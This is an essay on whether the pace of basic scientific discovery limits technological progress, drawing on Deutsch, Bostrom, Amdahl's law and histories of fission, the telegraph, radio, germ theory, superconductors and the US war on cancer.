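# Does Fundamental Science Limit Technological Progress?

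## What the question asks, and the kinds of knowledge a technology can lack

Technological progress is growth in what people can make and do. It depends on scientific discovery, engineering, money and equipment, and people have long argued over which of these holds the rest back. One answer is that the rate of basic discovery limits the rate of progress. Engineers can improve a device and make it cheaper if they already understand its principle, but if a technology depends on a law or effect that nobody has discovered, more or better engineers will not be able to create it. Even the best engineer in 1900 could not have designed a nuclear reactor, because nobody knew that a uranium nucleus can split.

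The answer matters to anyone who pays for research or forecasts its results. Bill Gates wanted carbon-free energy that was cheaper than oil, gas and coal and just as reliable, and he concluded that this would take a "miracle". According to *Making Technological Miracles*, an essay on research policy in The New Atlantis, he asked for government spending on energy research to double or even triple, and said he would "spend it all on fundamental research". Someone who thought the difficulty lay in factories and supply chains would spend the money differently. A forecaster faces a similar choice when estimating the effect of a sudden increase in the number of capable researchers, human or artificial.

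### Ceiling and pace

The claim that science limits technology can mean that it limits what anyone could ever build, or that it limits how soon they could build it. A device may be well within what is possible and still be three centuries away, and an argument that settles one question often doesn't address the other.

The Oxford physicist David Deutsch gives the boldest account of the ceiling. His paper *Constructor Theory* (2012) proposes restating physics as a theory of which transformations can be caused, which cannot, and why. Its basic unit is the task, a set of permitted starting states, each paired with an end state that counts as success. A constructor is anything that can perform a task and then perform it again, such as a catalyst or, roughly, a factory. A task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately a constructor could perform it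 or how well the constructor could retain its ability to do so.

Deutsch then argues by elimination. Suppose no law of nature forbids a task, yet nobody can perform it. The obstacle may be what he calls parochial, a shortage of knowledge or wealth that more knowledge or wealth would remove. Otherwise it would remain whatever anyone learned. But a true statement that such a permanent obstacle exists would itself express a law of nature forbidding the task, contradicting the premise. So people can achieve anything the laws of nature don't forbid, given the right knowledge. The version in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, which *Travelling at the speed of light* quotes, covers transformations "in a given time with given resources". That time is how long the process takes once somebody knows how to run it, not how long it takes to find out.

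Deutsch's principle may seem true by definition. *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism*, a sympathetic essay, raises the worry that it says only that if we know how to solve a problem, then we know how to solve it. The essay replies that the principle has content because it denies barriers, and this seems right as far as it goes. Deutsch denies that there are things physics allows but no knowledge could ever deliver. However, he counts any permanent obstacle as a law of nature, including obstacles nobody has yet noticed, so the principle gives little help with a particular device unless known laws already settle whether it is possible. Deutsch concedes part of this when he remarks that physics in its usual form can show that a task is impossible but cannot show that it is possible until somebody has designed a constructor for it.

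The dichotomy also leaves open whether anyone will ever create the right knowledge. Deutsch thinks people can. In an interview published in Horgan's *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he said that only the laws of physics impose insurmountable limits on creating knowledge, and he answered the title of *About Whether Solutions in General Are Possible* (2007) with "They always are." This thesis is stronger than the dichotomy, and the argument by elimination does not establish it.

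The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a related prediction, the Technological Completion Conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It holds that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give. His reason is that general improvement in instruments and understanding makes neglected routes easier, until even a tiny effort is enough. Bostrom recognizes that the conjecture could fail if a technology were consistent with physical law but so hard to develop that even an indefinitely long effort would never reach it, or if people never got round to developing it. One could also accept the conjecture but expect research to stop first. The possibility that a technology is too hard to develop separates Bostrom's view from Deutsch's optimism, because it means that a working recipe might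 exist that no search would ever find.

Bostrom says explicitly that none of this determines when a technology will arrive. Shifting research money can bring a capability forward, and he allows that if history were rerun, the Industrial Revolution might come at a very different time and place, or happen as a slow trickle of inventions. To foresee technologies, he recommends what Eric Drexler named "theoretical applied science", also called exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to show that a device nobody can yet build could work. A successful study of this kind doesn't establish when the device will be built.

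Physics limits the efficiency of some technologies. A wind turbine can capture no more than about 60 percent of the kinetic energy in the air (the Betz limit), and modern ones reach 40. The Shockley–Queisser limit for a solar cell with a single light-absorbing junction is about 34 percent, and a good silicon cell reached 26 percent when *Making Technological Miracles* appeared. The essay infers that these technologies have little room left to improve and that further progress requires new science. That inference is too quick, because a cell that stacks two absorbers can exceed the Shockley–Queisser limit without any new physics, and a limit on efficiency doesn't limit how cheaply a factory can make panels. Each limit applies to a particular design, and there may be other ways to provide what people want, which in this case is cheap electricity.

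### Four things a technology can lack

When people say that a technology is waiting for science, they may mean that it lacks any of four things. It may lack a fundamental law, a rule of nature such as quantum mechanics that does not follow from any deeper known rule. It may lack a phenomenon, an effect that nature produces under some conditions and that a device can exploit. It may lack intermediate knowledge, which consists of facts and theories about particular materials, organisms or processes. Known laws determine these in principle, but in practice people must measure or approximate them. Or it may lack know-how, the skills, tools, recipes and production methods that turn a known effect into a working device at a price somebody will pay.

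Fibre-optic communication needed all four. *RIP*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology on the physics behind a run of Nobel Prizes, supplies most of the history. The law was quantum theory, and the phenomenon was stimulated emission, in which radiation passing through excited matter triggers the release of more radiation of the same kind. The idea goes back to Einstein, and Charles Townes used it in a microwave amplifier. Intermediate knowledge came from Charles Kao, who worked out how pure a glass fibre would have to be for laser light to travel long distances through it. Manufacturers then had to learn to make such glass, and Zhores Alferov and Herbert Kroemer had to show how layers of different semiconductors could give a laser that runs at practical temperatures. In 1960, equally competent people could have disagreed about whether fibre optics was waiting for "science".

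Intermediate knowledge causes most of the confusion. Quantum mechanics governs a steel alloy or a protein, so in one sense physicists had the relevant science a century ago. But nobody can solve the equations exactly for so many particles. Deutsch argues that almost all processes involving large numbers of particles are intractably complex, and that only a small minority resolve into simple laws at a higher level. For the rest, people have to measure, or approximate and then check. A technology that depends on such a fact has to wait for research, with laboratories and failed experiments, even though the fundamental laws it needs are already known.

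A "basic discovery" can be the first finding of a fundamental law, a phenomenon, or a broad piece of intermediate knowledge. These differ greatly in how often they happen and how people look for them, so anyone claiming that basic discoveries limit progress needs to say which kind they mean. Gates's "fundamental research", for example, could mean the search for a new force of nature or for a better battery electrolyte.

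### Three hard cases

Faster-than-light travel is the clearest case of a ceiling. Relativity gives the energy of a moving body as γmc², where m is its mass, c is the speed of light, and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²) depends on its speed v. At 99 percent of the speed of light γ is about 7, at 99.99 percent it is about 71, and it grows without limit as v approaches c, so no finite amount of energy can accelerate the body to c or beyond. The obstacle is a law that physicists already know. The technology could arrive only if that law turned out to be wrong or incomplete in a way that allowed it, which would take a new fundamental law.

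Experiments sometimes overturn accepted principles. Deutsch recalls that experiments on radioactive beta decay in the 1920s seemed to show energy vanishing. Wolfgang Pauli guessed correctly that an unseen particle carried away the missing energy, so physicists could keep the principle of conservation of energy. But other experiments on beta decay refuted parity invariance, roughly the principle that nature treats left and right alike. A forecaster should therefore not assign faster-than-light travel a probability of exactly zero, though nothing in this history is evidence for it, and Deutsch does not claim that it is possible.

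A superconductor that works at room temperature and ordinary pressure is harder to classify. Superconductors carry current with no electrical resistance. Today's materials need deep cooling, and one that didn't could change power lines, magnets and much else. Physicists first saw superconductivity in mercury in 1911 and know the phenomenon well, but nobody has confirmed it under everyday conditions. The table gives the main steps, mostly as recounted in *Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026). Room temperature is about 293 kelvin (K), and one gigapascal (GPa) is roughly ten thousand atmospheres.

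| Year | Material | Superconducting up to | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1911 | Mercury | 4.2 K | ordinary |
| 1974 | Niobium–germanium film | 23.2 K | ordinary |
| 1987 | Yttrium–barium copper oxide | 93 K | ordinary |
| 1993 | Mercury-based copper oxide (Hg1223) | 133 K | ordinary |
| 1994 | Hg1223 | 164 K | 31 GPa |
| 2019 | Lanthanum hydride | 260 K | 190 GPa |
| 2025 | Lanthanum–scandium hydride (claim) | 271–298 K | 195–266 GPa |
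| 2026 | Hg1223 after a pressure quench | 151 K | ordinary |

The 2025 entry is a claim from *Room-Temperature Superconductivity at 298 K* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which reports thirteen successful runs. If the claim is correct, room temperature does not in itself prevent superconductivity, but a material that must be squeezed to two million atmospheres between two diamond tips can't be used in a cable. Past retractions are also a reason for caution. In 2022 *Nature* retracted a 2020 claim of superconductivity at about 15 °C, and in November 2023 it retracted a second claim, published earlier that year. As Centrum.cz's *Vědci oznámili supravodič při pokojové teplotě* points out, a retraction means the published evidence is no longer good enough. It does not show that the effect is impossible.

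The record temperature for superconductivity at ordinary pressure stood at 133 K from 1993 until March 2026. Deng and colleagues raised it by squeezing crystals about a tenth of a millimetre across to between 10 and 30 GPa, cooling them to 4.2 K and then suddenly releasing the pressure, so that part of the high-pressure behaviour remained. The best sample superconducted up to 151 K. Another showed a transition at 172 K once, but the team has not managed to reproduce it. The resulting state is fragile. One sample that had superconducted up to 147 K did so only up to 143 K after the researchers let it warm to room temperature. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers reach superconductivity at ambient pressure, record high temperature* puts the new record roughly 140 degrees short of room temperature.

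No known physical law rules out room-temperature superconductors. *Upper bounds on the highest phonon frequency and superconducting temperature* (Trachenko, Monserrat and Hutcheon, 2024) uses the fundamental constants to derive a limit on how fast atoms in a solid can vibrate. In conventional superconductors, those vibrations bind electrons into the pairs that carry the current, so the limit on vibration also limits the temperature at which these materials can superconduct. That upper limit is somewhere between 100 and 1,000 K, a very wide range, but one that reassuringly includes room temperature. A research plan published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026 also assumes that no physical law rules such materials out, according to UC Davis' *Roadmap to Room Temperature Superconductivity*. In *Paper published in PNAS*, Heil, who co-wrote the plan, lists prediction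 as the first of two grand challenges, even though methods for calculating superconductivity from first principles have advanced rapidly.

Still, "no known law forbids it" is a weaker claim than "no law forbids it". Superconductivity is a collective effect of enormous numbers of electrons, and nobody can work out such effects directly from the equations. Quantum mechanics could imply that no stable material superconducts above, say, 200 K at ordinary pressure, without anyone having derived this. Deutsch's remark about ruling tasks in applies here.

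The missing piece is a phenomenon, superconductivity under everyday conditions, and finding it depends on intermediate knowledge about particular compounds. That knowledge is still changing. For superconductivity to occur, electrons must form pairs, and the pairs must then move in concert. Tom's Hardware gives the usual account, in which heat breaks the pairs apart. *Учёные приблизились к пониманию препятствия для сверхпроводимости при комнатной температуре* (2026), a Russian-language news report from November, says that a team led by Ingmar Swart found pairs surviving at room temperature in a high-temperature superconductor. Swart thinks the main limit may be the coordination of the pairs. If he is right, a search for materials with stronger pairing would target the wrong step, at least in this family of materials.

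Fusion power doesn't depend on discovering a new phenomenon. Light nuclei fuse in every star, and hydrogen bombs have released fusion energy on Earth since the 1950s. In December 2022, the National Ignition Facility got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had delivered to it, though far less than the lasers had drawn from the grid. According to Deutsch's *The Beginning of Infinity*, physicists are confident that no law forbids a fusion reactor, in which case "it can only be a matter of knowing how".

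His "knowing how" covers a great deal. The easiest fuel, a mixture of two heavy forms of hydrogen, has to be hotter than a hundred million degrees, and in a magnetic reactor the hot gas, or plasma, is turbulent and leaks heat to the walls. Physicists have long known the laws that govern plasma, but they need experiments and very large simulations to work out how it will behave in a given machine. The reaction also releases fast neutrons, which knock atoms out of place in the surrounding structure, and engineers need to know how candidate materials will hold up after years of this damage. Both are shortages of intermediate knowledge. Engineers also need the know-how to build a plant that runs for months at a time and sells electricity at a competitive price. Deng and colleagues mention controlled fusion among the things that better superconductors could make possible, presumably because superconducting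 magnets hold the plasma in place. So a discovery in one field can ease a problem of know-how in another.

### A test for the binding constraint

Most technologies lack several things at once, so a list of shortages does not identify what holds a technology back. The useful test is to estimate how much sooner the technology would arrive if one input doubled and the others stayed the same. For example, a technology might be twenty years away at present rates. If doubling the engineering effort would bring it forward by six months and doubling laboratory capacity would bring it forward by eight years, laboratory capacity is the binding constraint.

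A formula from computing makes this more exact. Duraisamy, who works on turbulence, applied it to science in a blog post, Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*. If a fraction f of the work speeds up by a factor S and the rest does not change, the whole goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/S).

This is Amdahl's law, and setting S = 2 gives the doubling test. If 90 percent of a twenty-year wait depends on the input, doubling the input cuts the wait to 11 years. If 30 percent does, the wait falls only to 17 years. Even an unlimited supply of the input would leave waits of 2 and 14 years, respectively, because the remaining work takes as long as before.

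Duraisamy divides the work of science into deep thinking, routine labour, experiments and data, infrastructure and capital, and a final category that includes verification and regulation. He suggests that AI might address 90 percent of the bottleneck in pure mathematics, which would allow at most a tenfold speed-up. In commercial aviation, where prototypes, test flights, certification and fleet replacement take up the time, the share is perhaps 30 percent and the maximum speed-up about 1.4 times. He makes clear that these shares are illustrative guesses, and he grants that the categories are interdependent and that the shares could change once some threshold is crossed. The formula can be used to check whether someone's claimed speed-up is consistent with their own view of where the time goes, but that view has to come from elsewhere.

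The doubling test can miss the importance of inputs that must be used together. If a laboratory has one furnace and one person who can run it, adding only a second furnace or only a second operator changes nothing, but adding both doubles the output. Someone who doubled each input separately would wrongly conclude that neither mattered. The test's answer also holds only near the starting point, because once one shortage is relieved, another becomes the limit. Present spending is a poor guide to the answer because it shows where the average dollar goes, not what an additional dollar would achieve. *Making Technological Miracles* reports that American businesses put 77 percent of their research and development money into development and only about 7 percent into basic research. That split may be a mistake, or it may reflect how much testing and redesign a product takes.

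The test gives different results for the three cases. For faster-than-light travel, nobody could defend a claim that any doubling would move the date. For the superconductor, doubling the number of engineers designing cables would achieve almost nothing until somebody finds a material, but doubling the number of laboratories making and measuring compounds might achieve a good deal, or nothing if the material does not exist. For fusion, more money for test facilities, plasma theory or manufacturing would plausibly save some time, and it is hard to name one constraint that dominates.

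### Discovery as an output

Doubling the number of discoveries is harder to picture than doubling the number of engineers, because nobody can order a discovery. Discoveries come from research, which depends on intelligence, instruments, time and luck. Saying that technology is limited by science rather than by intelligence therefore compares an output with one of its inputs. If technology is held back by a missing discovery, the underlying shortage may be of intelligence or of any other input to research.

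To have content, the claim that science limits technology needs an added empirical premise, that discovery responds weakly to added intelligence. Economists would measure this response as an elasticity, here the percentage by which the rate of discovery rises when intelligence rises by one percent. Suppose that a technology needs one discovery and that, at the present rate, the expected wait for it is twenty years. With an elasticity of 1, doubling the intelligence applied to the problem halves the wait to ten years. Someone who said that science was the bottleneck would be right, but this would matter little, because added intelligence would speed up the science. With an elasticity of 0.2, the same doubling multiplies the rate by 2^0.2, about 1.15, and the wait is still more than seventeen years. Much of the disagreement over fundamental science and technological progress is about the size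 of this elasticity, which may well differ between a fundamental law, a phenomenon and a fact about an alloy.

The superconductor record shows how hard it is to estimate from history how strongly discovery responds to intelligence. Able physicists worked on the problem for 33 years after 1993 without raising the record at ordinary pressure, which looks like a weak response. Yet by 1994 they had the mercury compound, diamond presses and liquid helium, and they knew that pressure raised the compound's transition temperature to 164 K. Deng and colleagues added a procedure for combining these. A cleverer or larger community might have tried it in 2000, or it may have needed skill with tiny samples that took decades to build up, or the group's earlier trials of the method on simpler materials. Swart's result suggests more strongly that instruments were the limit, since his team had to develop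 special equipment to distinguish current carried by pairs from current carried by single electrons. Determining whether more intelligence speeds discovery in general requires evidence from many fields.

### The linear model and its critics

Much of the intuition that discovery comes first goes back to the linear model of innovation, in which basic research produces a discovery, applied research looks for uses, development turns a use into a product, and industry makes it. People usually associate the model with Vannevar Bush, who directed the US Office of Scientific Research and Development and wrote the 1945 report *Science, the Endless Frontier*. Bush argued that government had to pay for basic research, implying that markets would take care of applied research. The essay in *Issues in Science and Technology* traces the model to an older cultural habit of ranking mental work above manual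 work.

Even if the linear model were exactly right, it would show only that technology depends on basic science, not that a shortage of discoveries limits its pace. The slowest stage sets the pace, and that stage could be development. Discoveries could then go unused for decades, and a lack of basic science would not be holding back any technology, even though every technology depended on it.

The order itself is also doubtful. Stephen Kline, an engineer, and Nathan Rosenberg, an economic historian, gave the best-known alternative in "An Overview of Innovation" (1986). In their chain-linked model, an innovation usually starts with a perceived need and a design for meeting it. Designers revise the design if testing reveals problems, return to testing if production does, and may return to any point after customers complain. When they hit a problem, they look first to existing knowledge and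 call for new research only if that fails. On this account, research runs alongside the whole chain, and a shortage of science can appear at any stage, often as a narrow question about a material or a process. Engineers frequently discover the shortage.

Donald Stokes challenged a different assumption, that a piece of research is either basic or applied. In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), he classified research by whether the researcher seeks fundamental understanding and, separately, whether the researcher has a use in mind. Niels Bohr sought only understanding when he studied the structure of the atom, Thomas Edison sought only practical use, and Louis Pasteur sought both. Stokes called work like Pasteur's "use-inspired basic research". If much important science is of this kind, practical demand partly determines what scientists discover and how quickly.

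An essay in Issues in Science and Technology argues that Stokes did not go far enough. His scheme classifies research by the researcher's aims at the time, keeps the words "basic" and "applied", and allows science and technology to overlap only in Pasteur's quadrant. The essay proposes the terms discovery (new knowledge about the world) and invention (a new tool, device or process that serves a purpose), and recommends studying how each contributes to the other over decades. William Shockley, John Bardeen and Walter Brattain had to build a transistor to demonstrate the transistor effect. Later transistors confined their current to a thin flat layer, which let Klaus von Klitzing study conduction in two dimensions and discover the quantized Hall effect, in which a voltage rises in uniform steps. Alferov and Kroemer's layered semiconductors, which are useful in fast circuits and lasers, let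 Horst Störmer and Daniel Tsui observe something that behaved like a particle with a third of an electron's charge.

Six Nobel Prizes from one unusually successful field show that inventions can lead to discoveries. They don't show how often this happens, because a history selected for such connections will make them look common. But they do qualify the claim that engineering effort cannot make up for a missing discovery. The claim holds for a fixed stock of discoveries, but over a longer period some engineering effort goes into building the devices in which people find new phenomena. Von Klitzing made his measurement on a transistor, so he could not have made it before someone built one.

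## Cases where progress waited for a discovery

In many histories of technology, people wanted something, failed to get it, and got it soon after somebody made a discovery. Such a history supports the claim that the missing discovery was the binding constraint only if people had made a serious effort before the discovery, that effort had achieved little, and rapid progress came soon afterwards. If nobody was trying, the technology may have been missing only because nobody cared. If people were advancing steadily anyway, they could manage without the discovery. If half a century separates the discovery from the device, something else was probably missing too.

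### Nuclear energy

People hoped for atomic power long before they had any way to get it. H. G. Wells put atomic industry and atomic bombs into his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. In 1921 the physicist O. W. Richardson told the British Association for the Advancement of Science that controlling atomic energy would give an unlimited supply of power (*Energy in the Atom*, New Zealand Herald, 1921). He was building on experiments in which Ernest Rutherford had turned nitrogen into another element by firing alpha particles (fast helium nuclei) at it.

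On 11 September 1933 Rutherford told the same association that these hopes were "moonshine", according to the Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933). He had good reason, because getting protons up to the necessary speed took far more energy than the broken nuclei released, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*. Protons and alpha particles carry a positive charge, so nuclei repel them, and they lose energy by knocking electrons off the atoms they pass. Thousands of them stop for every one that hits a nucleus, and that one hit releases less energy than it took to accelerate them all.

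Accounts of the speech differ on how broad Rutherford's claim was. In one version, he limited it to the means and knowledge then available, and that claim was correct. In another, he thought it unlikely that anyone would ever control atomic energy well enough for commercial use. This broader claim assumed that nobody would find a different way to penetrate the nucleus, an assumption his argument about charged particles did not support.

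Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled Germany, read about the speech in a London newspaper. The neutron, which James Chadwick had identified the year before, has no charge, so nuclei do not repel it and it doesn't lose its energy to electrons. While crossing a street, Szilard realized that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a large enough lump of it could sustain a chain reaction. If each neutron leads on average to k more, one neutron becomes kⁿ after n rounds. The reaction dies out if k is below 1, but if k is 2, eighty rounds produce about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

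Szilard now had a mechanism but no material. He first suspected beryllium, because the published masses of nuclei implied that it had enough energy to fall apart into helium and a neutron. The published mass of helium turned out to be wrong, and beryllium is stable. In 1934 he applied for a British patent on the chain reaction, which he assigned to the Admiralty to keep it secret. He described how the heat would drive a turbine, but he could not name a fuel that would work. Some of his proposed reactions needed neutrons bound in pairs or fours, and there was no good evidence that such groups existed. An early version of the application mentioned uranium and thorium as elements of the right general sort, but he took that passage out.

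He also considered testing all 92 elements one by one, and planned to hire someone for the tedious work. He asked the chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann for £2,000, which Weizmann tried but failed to raise. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, a summary from the US Department of Energy, Szilard was relatively unknown in nuclear physics and found little support. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalls spending two weeks of 1938 in Rochester, New York, testing indium, which had puzzled him because it seemed to have too many radioactive forms. Neutrons did not split it, and he gave up on the chain reaction. In a letter dated 21 December 1938, he asked the Admiralty to withdraw his patent.

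The next day Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, submitted a paper reporting that uranium bombarded with neutrons produces barium, an element little more than half as heavy. The uranium nucleus had split. Szilard heard the news in January 1939 and saw at once that the fragments should release neutrons. He reinstated the patent, borrowed $2,000 from a friend, rented a gram of radium and got permission to work at Columbia University. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn looked for the neutrons, using equipment Zinn had already built, and found them in one afternoon.

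After that, progress was fast. Szilard and Enrico Fermi tried uranium in water, which slows neutrons, making them more likely to split uranium. The physicist George Placzek pointed out that water also absorbs too many of them. By July 1939 Szilard had calculated that graphite would probably work much better. Fermi's reactor in Chicago, built of graphite and uranium, sustained a chain reaction on 2 December 1942, four years after the discovery of fission. The first bomb test followed on 16 July 1945. The Manhattan Project, which built the bomb, employed more than 130,000 people, according to the National Park Service.

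Even 130,000 people could not have built a reactor in 1933 without knowing what to put in it, so in this sense the case fits the claim very well. Szilard's reasoning let him see, within moments of learning about fission, what it meant and what to measure next. But he already had the general idea in 1933, and five more years of thinking about it did not tell him which element to use.

### Fission before its discovery

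Physicists began splitting uranium in 1934 without knowing it. *On the belated discovery of fission* (Pearson, 2015) reconstructs how they missed it.

In Rome, Fermi's group bombarded one element after another with neutrons. Most of the heavier ones absorbed a neutron and turned into the next element up, so Fermi expected uranium, the heaviest element then known, to produce a new element 93. He found at least four kinds of radioactivity where he expected one or two. He showed that one did not belong to any element between 86 and 92, and concluded that it came from something heavier than uranium. He did not check much lighter elements because physicists believed that a neutron could knock nothing larger than an alpha particle out of a nucleus. The accepted theory of nuclear reactions supported this belief, putting the chance of uranium splitting into equal halves at 10⁻⁴⁵³ times the chance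 of its ejecting an alpha particle.

The German chemist Ida Noddack objected almost immediately that Fermi had not ruled out the nucleus breaking into several large pieces. Fermi knew of her paper but did nothing about it. His colleague Emilio Segrè later suggested that this was because Noddack and her husband had once wrongly claimed to have discovered another element. Fermi also performed an experiment that could have revealed fission, using a detector that registers bursts of electric charge. But he was looking for alpha particles produced when neutrons hit the uranium, so he wrapped the uranium in aluminium foil to block the alpha particles it gives off naturally. The foil also stopped the fission fragments. Other groups apparently saw the huge pulses that fragments cause and blamed faulty electronics. In 1936 Strassmann told the physicist Lise Meitner that he had evidence of barium,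 and she told him to throw it away.

Once Hahn and Strassmann finally trusted their chemistry, Meitner and her nephew Otto Frisch explained the result within days. They pictured the nucleus as a drop of liquid. Surface tension holds the drop together, while the electrical repulsion between protons pushes it apart. In a nucleus as heavy as uranium, the two almost balance, so a neutron can make the drop wobble until it divides. Niels Bohr, whose own ideas went into the explanation, exclaimed, "Oh, what idiots we have all been!" Physicists had used the liquid-drop picture since 1930, but only for a drop at rest.

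Pearson argues that Frisch's confirming experiment was no harder to perform in 1935 than in 1939, and that Szilard would surely have pursued Noddack's suggestion if he had heard of it. Two members of Fermi's group also thought they could have found fission as early as 1935. If they are right, nuclear energy could not be developed until fission was discovered, but from 1934 several laboratories already had results that would have revealed it if somebody had interpreted them correctly. More intelligence, or just better communication between chemists and physicists, might have saved about four years. So might a modest amount of money, because by the autumn of 1934 Szilard and a colleague had developed the neutron source that he later used at Columbia, and uranium was on his list of 92 elements. Money would not have helped before 1932, when nobody had neutrons to work with.

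The case therefore only partly meets the condition of serious effort. Several of the world's best laboratories were studying the nucleus, but almost nobody apart from Szilard was trying to release its energy on a large scale.

### Electromagnetism and the telegraph

A letter in the *Scots Magazine* proposed an electric telegraph in 1753, with a separate wire for each letter of the alphabet, and people built versions of it over the next sixty years. In 1809 Samuel Thomas von Sömmerring used current from a battery to make bubbles in labelled tubes at the receiving end. In 1816 Francis Ronalds sent signals through eight miles of wire strung up in his garden near London. He offered his invention to the Admiralty, which replied that telegraphs of any kind were now "wholly unnecessary". His telegraph used static electricity, which leaks away in damp air.

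In 1820 the Danish physicist Hans Christian Oersted found that an electric current turns a compass needle. This gave inventors a simple, sensitive way to detect a current at the end of a wire, and André-Marie Ampère suggested using it for a telegraph that same year. Carl Friedrich Gauss and Wilhelm Weber had a working line across Göttingen in 1833. William Cooke and Charles Wheatstone patented a commercial system in 1837, and Samuel Morse opened his line from Washington to Baltimore in 1844.

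The first commercial patent came seventeen years after Oersted's discovery, which was quick compared with the previous seven decades, but a second obstacle had delayed it. In the 1820s Peter Barlow tested the effect over just 200 feet of wire, found that it weakened badly and concluded that a telegraph was impractical. Joseph Henry showed around 1831 how to match the battery and the winding of an electromagnet to a long wire, and he rang a bell through a mile of it. Oersted had supplied the missing phenomenon, but the telegraph also required intermediate knowledge about how currents behave in long circuits, which took about ten more years.

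Electrical generators depended on a scientific discovery, but their absence before it is weak evidence that people were being held back. Michael Faraday discovered in 1831 that moving a magnet near a wire produces a current, and within a year Hippolyte Pixii had used the effect to build a hand-cranked generator. Engineers had not spent the previous decades trying and failing to build one, because batteries supplied the current they needed and there were not yet electric lights or electrically powered factories that needed more. Large power stations came only in the 1880s, after long work on generator design and on the lamps that would use the power.

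Electric motors depended on a discovery by Faraday, who made a wire rotate continuously around a magnet in 1821. The New Atlantis claims that they also depended on the work of James Clerk Maxwell, but Moritz Jacobi drove a boat with an electric motor in 1838, when Maxwell was seven years old. Engineers used the phenomenon Faraday had found to make useful machines for decades before Maxwell supplied the general law.

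### Radio

Radio depended much more on knowing the physical law. In the 1860s Maxwell described electricity and magnetism with a single set of equations, which implied that electric and magnetic disturbances travel through empty space as waves, at the speed of light. Heinrich Hertz produced and detected such waves between 1886 and 1888. Guglielmo Marconi used them to send signals more than a mile in 1895 and across the English Channel in 1899, and he reported receiving a signal across the Atlantic in 1901.

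Others had tried to telegraph without wires by different means. Morse sent currents through water in the 1840s. William Preece of the British Post Office used induction, Faraday's discovery that a changing current in one wire produces a current in another. In 1892 he signalled across about three miles of the Bristol Channel, but the method needed long parallel wires on each shore, and a wider gap required longer wires, so it could not reach a ship in the middle of the ocean. This case comes closer to meeting all three conditions than any other here. There had been serious if scattered effort, that effort had reached a dead end, and somebody had a working system within seven years of Hertz's experiments.

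Even so, David Hughes had encountered radio waves before Hertz without identifying them. In 1879 he noticed that sparks from his apparatus caused clicks in a telephone receiver with no wire between them, and he walked down a London street listening to the clicks at distances of several hundred yards. Senior members of the Royal Society saw this and told him that it was ordinary induction, and he didn't publish. Hughes had observed an effect without knowing the law behind it, much as Fermi's group later did with fission. Hertz knew Maxwell's theory, so he knew which measurements would distinguish a wave from induction. A fundamental law can speed up technology by helping people identify what they have already found.

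### Infectious disease

Doctors had always tried to cure infections, but before the middle of the nineteenth century they had little to show for their efforts apart from vaccination against smallpox and a few drugs, such as quinine for malaria. Most of them blamed epidemics on bad air or an imbalance in the body. They lacked a broad piece of intermediate knowledge, that particular microbes cause particular diseases. Louis Pasteur's work on fermentation and decay in the 1850s and 1860s made this idea plausible. Robert Koch traced anthrax to a bacterium in 1876 and tuberculosis to another in 1882.

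Some results came quickly. The surgeon Joseph Lister read Pasteur, reasoned that microbes were infecting wounds, and began treating wounds with carbolic acid in 1865. Deaths among his amputation patients fell from 16 of 35 to 6 of 40, though these numbers are small and he had no control group. The evidence from diphtheria is better. Friedrich Loeffler grew the bacterium in 1884, other researchers showed that it kills by producing a toxin, and Emil von Behring and Shibasaburo Kitasato reported an antitoxin in 1890. When a Paris children's hospital began using antitoxin routinely in 1894, deaths among its diphtheria patients fell from about half to about a quarter.

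Tuberculosis took much longer to treat than diphtheria. Koch announced a remedy in 1890, but it failed. Doctors had no drug that reliably killed the bacterium in a patient until they tried streptomycin in the 1940s, more than sixty years after Koch had identified the cause. Death rates from tuberculosis fell a long way in the meantime, and historians still argue over how much of this came from better food, better housing or the isolation of patients. Germ theory had led to a treatment for diphtheria within a decade because diphtheria does most of its damage through one toxin, which an antibody can neutralize. Treating tuberculosis required a chemical that would poison the microbe and spare the patient, and researchers could not tell from germ theory where to find one.

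Medicine made some progress before germ theory. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made the doctors in a Vienna maternity ward wash their hands in chlorinated lime, and the death rate fell from above 10 percent in bad months to around 2 percent. He thought they had been carrying particles from corpses, which was close enough to the truth for handwashing to work. Most doctors ignored him, partly because he could not explain the result in terms they accepted.

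### The war on cancer

In all of these cases, people already know the outcome when they judge what was missing. The American campaign against cancer is useful because scientists argued in advance about whether the necessary discoveries had been made.

In December 1969, a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* addressed to President Richard Nixon read, "You can cure cancer." The argument was that a country that could put a man on the moon should also be able to cure cancer. The cancer researcher Sol Spiegelman disagreed. Cook quotes him in a blog post as saying that an all-out effort then would be like attempting a moon landing without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. In the terms used here, he was saying that cancer research lacked intermediate knowledge so basic that engineering could not begin.

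*Cancer Crusade* (Rettig, 1977) describes how the supporters won anyway. Mary Lasker, a campaigner for medical research, and her allies persuaded the Senate to set up a panel, which reported in December 1970. The panel conceded that nobody fully understood the nature of cancer, but told sceptics that fundamental advances in the previous decade had opened up far more promising lines of research than ever before, and that spending was grossly inadequate to exploit them. Supporters could also point to new work on viruses and to several types of cancer that drugs could already cure. One supporter argued that scientists disliked targeted programmes partly because these have to pursue many leads at once, and some are bound to fail. The National Institutes of Health and most biomedical scientists opposed the legislation, but it passed the Senate 79 to 1 and, in a revised form, the House 350 to 5.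 Nixon signed the National Cancer Act on 23 December 1971.

*The War Against Cancer*, an article in Newsweek, reported that Nixon had asked in his State of the Union message that year for the kind of effort that "split the atom and took man to the moon". He was wrong about the atom, which a few chemists had split without trying to while working with a small quantity of uranium. The concentrated effort came later, to build the bomb. The article was more cautious than Nixon and warned that no cure was in sight.

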